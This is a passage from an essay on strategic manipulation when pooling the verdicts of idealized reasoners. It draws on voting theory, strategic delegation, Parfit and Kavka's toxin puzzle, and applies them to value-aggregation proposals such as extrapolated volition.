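When critics pointed out that voters could exploit his method, Borda replied that it was "only intended for honest men". A designer of idealized reasoners can guarantee honesty, which real elections can't. Dowding and van Hees (2006; journal version 2008) argue in *In Praise of Manipulation* that nobody should want this guarantee, because strategic voting often isn't dishonest and democracy benefits from the opportunity for it.

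Dowding and van Hees begin with a hypothetical from the American presidential election of 2000. One supporter of Ralph Nader could make Al Gore win instead of George W. Bush by switching their vote to Gore. The voter prefers Nader, but votes for Gore to get him elected. Dowding and van Hees call this sincere manipulation, and compare it to buying beer because one can't afford champagne.

Manipulation is insincere, in their sense, when someone supports one option to bring about another. In their example, x wins unless some other option has more first places than any rival. Of four voters, one puts x first, one puts y first and two put z first, so z wins. The voter who favours x likes z least. If that voter puts y first instead, y and z tie and x wins.

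A rule is immune to insincere manipulation if any person or group who can gain by misreporting can also gain by naming the result they are aiming for. Dowding and van Hees prove that a rule is immune exactly when it is top-monotonic, meaning that the winner stays the same if some voters change their rankings to put that winner first. Plurality is top-monotonic, so they conclude that someone who objects to manipulation only because it is insincere has a strong reason to favour plurality.

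The mean fails the test because the honest reports of 40, 50 and 90 give 60, but if A then switched to 60, the result would rise to 66.7. A's report of 0 is insincere by their definition, since A names 0 to get 46.7. The only number A could both name and get is 70, the average of the other two reports, and A likes that less than 60, so this part of their defence doesn't cover A.

The other part does, because it applies to sincere and insincere manipulation alike. In his 1973 dissertation, Satterthwaite gave five objections to strategic voting: it gives skilled voters an unfair advantage, wastes effort on finding out what others want, encourages people to hide their preferences, makes politicians' voting records harder to interpret, and makes results less predictable. Dowding and van Hees reply that most of these problems come from unequal information rather than manipulation itself. The chance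 to vote strategically gives citizens a reason to learn how their voting system works, find out what others want and form coalitions, all of which they consider good for democracy. On fairness, they say equality means one vote each, which people may use as they like, and A could make the same argument about having one report.

This has some force as a defence of ordinary politics, but much less when the voters are idealized. Reasoners who have had years to study the question and one another's views don't need an incentive to become informed. Better information wouldn't remove A's advantage either. B and C know the rule as well as A does and could work out their own best misreports, but they refuse to submit them.

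Satterthwaite's point about hidden preferences, however, becomes more serious. A needs to know the other verdicts to find the best misreport, so reasoners who expect to be exploited have a reason to conceal or misstate their views while they are still deliberating. That would spoil the shared reflection that Yudkowsky wants. Dowding and van Hees answer that deceit is part of social life and gives people a reason to learn more about each other. That is a sensible response when nobody can prevent deceit, but a designer who can specify the reasoners does not have to accept deceit.

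The two sides also want different things from a vote. Dowding and van Hees object to treating democracy as a device for counting preferences that people already have. The designer of a pooling procedure can agree that people should argue, persuade and compromise before they reach their verdicts, but still needs to count those verdicts at the end. Dowding and van Hees limit their argument to democratic decisions, and concede that manipulation may sometimes cause severe inequality, inefficiency or randomness.

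Their beer example does show that a designer should define sincerity carefully. If a group has to choose among three candidates and everyone knows that A's favourite can't win, A may sincerely answer "Which of these should we choose?" with a second choice. A designer who wants to know A's favourite should ask for that instead.

### Is required sincerity circular?

Honesty is a moral standard. If a designer pools idealized judgments to find out which moral standards people would accept, requiring the reasoners to be honest seems to assume part of the answer. Firth kept virtues out of his definition to avoid a problem of this kind.

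Every idealization makes similar choices. Firth made his observer impartial, which many people would consider a moral ideal. Choosing the mean over the median determines how much influence people with extreme views have, and choosing who takes part determines whose views matter. This is a common reply, but a designer could also use it to justify making the reasoners pious or obedient, so it doesn't answer Enoch's question. A designer who says only that 60 is a better result than 46.7 is adjusting the procedure to get a result they already wanted.

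A more convincing reply is that a procedure can rely on honest answers without assuming that dishonesty is wrong. A pollster who asks whether it is acceptable to lie to the tax authorities needs truthful answers, because false ones would make the poll useless. Truthful answers may show that most people think such lies are acceptable. Requiring sincerity can be justified in the same way, however the moral questions turn out.

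That justification applies only to the report. The circularity is real if honesty also shapes the deliberation, as it did when a horror of deception lowered A's verdict on undercover work from 40 to 10. If the designer asked this version of A whether deception is ever right, the answer would partly reflect the designer's own specification. So on questions about honesty, a designer has good reason to leave A's motives alone and instead read the verdict directly, restrict what A can submit, or hold a real random dictatorship.

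## Can sincere reasoners still influence the pooled result strategically?

If the designer reads A's verdict directly, or blocks every other report, A can't submit a false number but can still influence which verdict the designer gets. Suppose each of the three people in the budget example may choose a delegate to deliberate in their place, and the designer guarantees that the delegates report sincerely. A thinks the project deserves 40 percent, but picks a delegate who sincerely believes, after full reflection, that it deserves 0. C picks one who sincerely believes it deserves 100, and B picks one who agrees with B. The honest reports are 0, 50 and 100, and their mean is 50, the same as when everyone lies.

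The match arises because a delegate whose sincere verdict is x has exactly the same effect on the result as a false report of x. A person who can choose any delegate can therefore achieve any result that a liar could. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem thus applies to choosing a delegate just as it applies to choosing a report. If the pooling rule were the median or a random dictatorship, A would do best to pick a delegate who agreed with A.

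Few proposals let people openly name a substitute, but some allow something close to it. Christiano's simulated person may share the work with simulations of other people, and could choose them for their opinions. Yudkowsky's AI would extrapolate us toward the people we wish we were, so the living A might gain by wishing to be someone with less sympathy for the project.

### Why it can pay to hire someone who disagrees with you

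Economists call this strategic delegation. John Vickers made the point in a 1985 article, which Daughety (1989) reprinted as *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, that I may prefer the results when an agent with different preferences makes my decisions. In his example, a newcomer is deciding whether to enter a monopolist's market, and profits from entering only if the monopolist doesn't fight. Once the newcomer is in, the monopolist earns more by sharing the market than by fighting, so the newcomer will enter if the monopolist cares only about profit. But if the monopolist's owners have hired a manager who everyone knows would rather fight, the newcomer stays out and the owners earn more.

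Vickers and several other economists also applied the idea to firms that compete over how much to produce. In these models, as Meccheri and Fanti (2012) describe them, each owner first writes a contract that rewards the manager for a combination of profit and sales, and the managers then compete. For example, suppose two firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is 100 minus their total output. An owner can make the manager more aggressive by adding a reward for each unit sold.

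| Extra reward per unit | Output of each firm | Price | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None at either firm | 33.3 and 33.3 | 33.3 | 1,111 and 1,111 |
| 25 at the first firm only | 50 and 25 | 25 | 1,250 and 625 |
| 20 at both firms | 40 and 40 | 20 | 800 and 800 |

The first owner gains from the contract because the other firm expects high output and cuts back. If the other firm didn't know about the contract, it would go on producing 33.3, and the first owner would lose money by offering it. But the second owner has the same incentive, and when both offer the contracts that are best for them, both end up poorer than if neither had offered one.

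Besley and Coate studied a case much closer to pooling verdicts in *Centralized versus Decentralized Provision of Local Public Goods* (1999; journal version 2003). Two districts each elect one citizen to a legislature, which sets public spending in both districts and pays for it with an equal tax on everyone. The representatives act on their own tastes and never pretend to have others. In the cooperative version of the model, the legislature maximizes the two representatives' total utility.

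Suppose everyone cares as much about public goods in the other district as in their own. The legislature then spends the mean of the shares of income that the two representatives favour. If the typical voter wants 10 percent in one district and 20 percent in the other, representatives who shared these preferences would settle on 15 percent. But the first district does better to elect someone who sees no value in public spending, and the second responds by electing someone who wants to spend 40 percent. The legislature then spends 20 percent. Besley and Coate describe the districts as pulling in opposite directions until at least one has elected the most extreme candidate it can, as happens with A and C.

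Delegation can also go wrong when the districts agree. Suppose both want to spend 20 percent, but each cares only about public goods in its own district. Half the cost of a district's own projects then falls on the other, so each elects someone keener on spending than its voters are. If m is the share the voters want, the model's formula for the representative's preferred share is

2m / (1 + m),

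which is one third when m is 20 percent. Both districts spend a third of their income, and voters in both are worse off than if they had elected people like themselves.

In the uncooperative version, one representative is picked at random to hold all the power and ignores the other's wishes. Voters then want a representative exactly like themselves, because their representative matters only when deciding alone. This is a random dictatorship, and it removes the incentive to choose a delegate strategically for the same reason that it removes the incentive to misreport. When voters do delegate strategically, the distortion doesn't always favour spending. In a later model by Cheikbossian (2015), in which each district sets its own policy, voters may choose either "conservative" or "liberal" representatives, depending on how far the districts' public goods complement one another.

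### Distortions that nobody chose

A person can benefit from distorted preferences without having picked them. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, asked whether people who pursue their true payoff would outcompete people who pursue something slightly different, such as someone overconfident, spiteful or altruistic. Let t measure how distorted player i's preferences are, and let xᵢ and xⱼ be the actions of player i and the opponent. A small distortion changes i's true payoff πᵢ at the rate

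(∂πᵢ/∂xᵢ)(dxᵢ/dt) + (∂πᵢ/∂xⱼ)(dxⱼ/dt).

The first term is the effect of i's own changed behaviour. It is zero at the start, because an undistorted player is already responding optimally to the opponent's action, and a slight departure from the best action barely lowers the player's payoff. The second term is the effect of the opponent's response, and there is no general reason for it to be zero. In the two-firm example, a reward of 1 per unit would cost the owner only 0.25 in profit if the other firm didn't react, but because it does, the owner gains about 11.

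Heifetz and colleagues prove that in almost every game of the kind they consider, a player benefits from some distortion in one direction or the other. If more successful types spread by inheritance, education or imitation, the population never settles on people who maximize their true payoff. They add that the result also applies to hired delegates.

The theorem applies only to games in which people choose from a continuous range of actions and the equilibrium isn't at the end of that range, since a player already at the limit may not respond to a small distortion. The players must also have some idea of one another's preferences. In one example, Heifetz and colleagues show that distortions survive when players see each other's preferences with some random error. But *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) found that if nobody can observe preferences, a stable outcome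 must be a Nash equilibrium of the true payoffs, so there is nothing to gain from a distortion. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* (DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton) objects that such models artificially limit the strategies available to agents. The results weaken if agents can, for example, imitate a population's inefficient behaviour while cooperating among themselves.

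In the budget example, A gains nothing by choosing a delegate with different views if the delegates are free to lie. Like the strategic proxies, the delegates would reach a result that nobody can improve by substituting a false verdict for their own, and A's delegate would report 0 anyway. Requiring sincerity creates an incentive to delegate strategically, because A's own verdict would enter the mean as 40, which gives A a reason to find a delegate who sincerely favors 0.

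Keeping the delegates' views private doesn't help here, although it would in the economists' models. In those models, the aggressive manager earns money for the owner only by frightening the rival, so the rival has to know about the contract. A's delegate lowers the mean directly, whether or not B and C know the delegate's views.

Selection could have the same effect without anyone scheming. Suppose a city repeats its budget exercise every year, and neighbourhoods copy the habits of thought of the neighbourhoods that received the most money. Neighbourhoods whose members sincerely overrate their own projects would receive more, so their way of thinking would spread. A process that settles a civilization's values only once would leave no time for this selection, but the participants may bring habits that spread in earlier contests for influence.

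### Can a reasoner steer its own verdict?

Instead of hiring a delegate, A could adopt the views it would have wanted the delegate to hold. An idealized reasoner with years to spare could look for arguments that push its view of the project toward 0 and then report truthfully. By A's original standards, the pooled result would improve from 60 to 46.7.

Derek Parfit saw why an inability to lie might encourage this. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines that cheap and accurate lie detectors have made everyone transparent. Self-interested people can no longer successfully pretend to be trustworthy, so others exclude them from agreements that would benefit everyone. It would then be rational for them to become really trustworthy, even though they would later keep promises at a loss. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality". By the self-interested person's own theory, it is irrational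 to keep such a promise, but it would also be irrational to get rid of the disposition to keep it. A reasoner whose verdict the designer can read is transparent in the same way, so it can change the result only by changing the verdict itself.

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) concerns whether anyone can do so at will. In the puzzle, a billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention, and you are free to change your mind once the money is in your account. But you know that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink, and if you plan to change your mind, you don't intend to drink.

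Kavka concludes that you can't intend to drink the toxin, or can only with extreme difficulty, because intentions depend on reasons for acting and not on the benefits of having the intention. He compares intention to belief, which depends on evidence. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide but not universal agreement with the puzzle's central claim that ordinary rational agents couldn't form this intention.

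A is in much the same position as the person facing the billionaire's scanner. A would benefit from believing that the project deserves 0, but the benefit isn't evidence about the project. This gives a designer some reassurance, because A can easily type a false number but can't adopt a false belief just by deciding to. Reading verdicts directly doesn't remove the incentive to change them, however. Even though the billionaire's scanner works perfectly, you still want to change what it detects, and the difficulty of doing so is what protects the billionaire.

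Kavka's contract also forbids certain tricks, including hiring a hypnotist, forgetting the relevant facts and arranging a penalty for not drinking. A designer would have to write similar prohibitions into the idealization. Parfit explains why such a trick usually has to include forgetting. Someone who is fatally ill might pay a hypnotist to make them believe they are healthy, but they couldn't keep the belief if they remembered where it came from. A would likewise have to forget that the search for arguments against the project was strategic.

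Steering a belief is also riskier than lying. Suppose A succeeds in believing in 0, but B and C have concluded 20 and 10. The result is 10, which the original A would have thought far too low. A liar could have reported 90 at the last moment and got exactly 40, but the converted A no longer wants to. In a grimmer example from Parfit, a man on a desert island makes himself ignore all threats to escape slavery. His captor forgets this and threatens to blow up the island unless the man hands over a coconut, but he refuses and both die.

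### Would a good idealization already exclude this?

Parfit insists that the benefits of having a belief don't support it. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), he argues against David Gauthier's view that acting on a disposition is rational if having it is in our interests. Parfit imagines a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but it would be very odd to conclude that anything he does while insane, such as burning his own manuscripts, is rational too.

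Parfit explains that a person can have practical reasons to acquire a belief, because it would be useful, without having epistemic reasons to think it true. This distinction gives the designer good grounds to exclude a belief that A acquired for its effect on the average. Idealization is supposed to remove error, and such a belief is no better supported than one acquired by mistake. Excluding it doesn't require giving A honesty or any other virtue, so the distortion argument has less force here than against adding a motive for honesty.

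On questions of fact, a reasoner who handles evidence properly would have trouble steering the pooled result by choosing what to study anyway. If A's estimate of 40 is a proper average over what further study might show, A can't expect further study to lower it on average. Suppose A keeps studying until the estimate either falls to 30 or rises to 100. If it moves in small steps, A has a six in seven chance of ending at 30 and a one in seven chance of ending at 100, so the average is still 40. If A reads only the project's critics, A knows this and should discount what they say. A reasoner who already knows everything relevant has no evidence left to select.

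HCH is more vulnerable because each copy of Hugh sees so little. Hugh could ask the machine only about a project's costs, receive true answers and sincerely arrive at a low figure. His choice of questions would have determined the result, even though nobody lied or made an arithmetic mistake. A designer who checked each answer separately for sincerity would not detect the problem.

Values are even harder to protect. Suppose A spends several years with people whom a similar project harmed, comes to care about them more than anything else, and now thinks the project deserves nothing. A has made no factual error, and A's new values may be consistent. A also doesn't have to forget why the visit began. Someone who takes up running to please a friend can come to love it while remembering the original reason. Caring about a group of people may likewise survive such a memory, whereas the belief of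 Parfit's patient would not.

A designer could require the reasoner to choose what to study without regard to how it would affect the pooled result. This would exclude A's plan, but A might make the same visit in an honest attempt to understand the project. Only the purpose would differ, and A may not be sure what that purpose is. If the order in which people hear arguments affects the values they end up with, then requiring information, time, calm and consistency isn't enough to determine A's idealized verdict.

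### When several numbers are equally honest

The budget question has a fixed unit, since 40 percent of a budget means the same to everyone. If a designer instead asks the reasoners to rate how good two projects are from 0 to 100, they may be free to choose their numbers without lying.

Suppose A rates project X at 60 and project Y at 55, B rates them at 50 and 70, and C rates them at 50 and 60. Y wins, with an average of 61.7 against 53.3. But A could decide that 100 means "the better of these two" and 0 means "the worse", which is a reasonable way to use an undefined scale. A's ratings become 100 and 0, and X wins by 66.7 to 43.3. Both sets of A's ratings correctly reflect A's preference for X. If B and C stretch their ratings too, Y wins again, but the average now shows only that two of the three people prefer it.

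Adding a third option restricts A only slightly. If A thinks Z is as far below Y as Y is below X, then ratings of 60, 55 and 50 represent that judgment, as do 100, 50 and 0. In general, if u is an accurate set of ratings, so is au + b for any positive a and any b that keeps the numbers on the scale. A sincerity requirement that covers only the order of the options and the relative size of the gaps allows all of these ratings. Reading A's mind doesn't solve the problem either, because A may have no numbers in mind until the designer says what the numbers mean.

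A scale with fixed units leaves much less room for strategic reporting. A's opinion may be vague enough that A considers any figure from 35 to 45 percent an equally fair report of it. If all three have five points of leeway in each direction and use it, they report 35, 45 and 95, and the result is 58.3 instead of 60. Fixing the scale does not stop A from misleading the others during the deliberation by telling only convenient truths.

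The simplest way to fix a scale is to require every reasoner to give 100 to their best option and 0 to their worst. Each reasoner then has only one honest set of ratings, but someone who barely prefers X has as much influence as someone who cares about nothing else. Influence also depends on which options are listed. Suppose A would rate X at 60 and Y at 55 before rescaling. If these are the only options, the ratings become 100 and 0. If the list also includes a terrible option that A rates at 0, they become 100 and 91.7, so A has far less influence on the choice between X and Y. Ecoffet and Lehman's variance voting had a similar problem with its doomsday action.

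A designer can instead tie the ends of the scale to the same two outcomes for everyone. A rating of 70 would mean the reasoner is indifferent between the option and a lottery with a 70 percent chance of the better outcome and a 30 percent chance of the worse one. The designer can then say exactly what a sincere report would be. But the outcomes have to suit the question. If 0 meant human extinction, almost every way of spending a city's budget would get nearly the same rating, and rounding might decide the result. Two reasoners may also disagree about how much better one outcome is than the other, even if their ratings are identical.

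### Repairs before the deliberation begins

A designer can prevent strategic delegation by putting everyone through the same idealization procedure, which no participant gets to choose. A's verdict then comes from A, who gets the same information, the same amount of time and the same order of arguments as everyone else. A can no longer hire a delegate who believes in 0, and A also has less freedom to choose a convenient course of study.

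Someone has to choose the procedure, though, and the participants may have views about it. Suppose a second procedure, which presents the arguments in a different order, would lead A, B and C to verdicts of 30, 45 and 75, making the result 50 instead of 60. Someone who now thinks the project deserves 40 or 50 percent, and can foresee this, has a reason to support the second procedure even if it is a worse way to reflect. Yudkowsky wants to ask people how they would want a volition to be extrapolated, which would invite this sort of lobbying. Settling the procedure before anyone can predict its verdicts would be safer, but the designer would then lose the participants' advice about what good reflection involves.

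A common procedure also starts from people as they are, so people can influence the result by changing themselves beforehand. If the living A knows that the designer will model A's mind next year, A can use the year to cultivate a dislike of the project. A designer could avoid this by modelling people from records made before the plan was announced. Such records would probably be less complete and would leave out whatever people had honestly learned since.

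Another fix is to record the verdict before the reasoner learns that anyone will pool it. A thinks about the project and arrives at 40, and the designer records that figure. The designer can then tell A everything, since A can no longer change the record. While deliberating, A has no reason to look for convenient arguments or choose generous numbers on a vague scale.

This repair brings back concealment and its difficulties. A may infer the pooling rule during the years of reflection, and some questions, like whether to approve an irreversible action, have no right answer until the reasoner knows how the answers combine. But this secret is easier to keep than the one in Bostrom's parliament, because it has to last only until the reading and the designer can keep it by staying silent instead of creating a false belief. A reasoner who does find out still has to change a verdict, not just a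 number. If A works out the rule the day before the reading, A probably won't have time to act on it.

Choosing when to read A's verdict is still difficult. An early reading reflects less deliberation, while a late one gives A more time to discover the pooling and act on it. A designer who can read verdicts could read A's every few months and also record when A first thinks about pooling. If the verdict stayed at 40 for ten years and began to fall soon after that thought, the change would be suspicious, and the designer could use the last reading from before A thought about pooling. But this might discard an honest change of mind.
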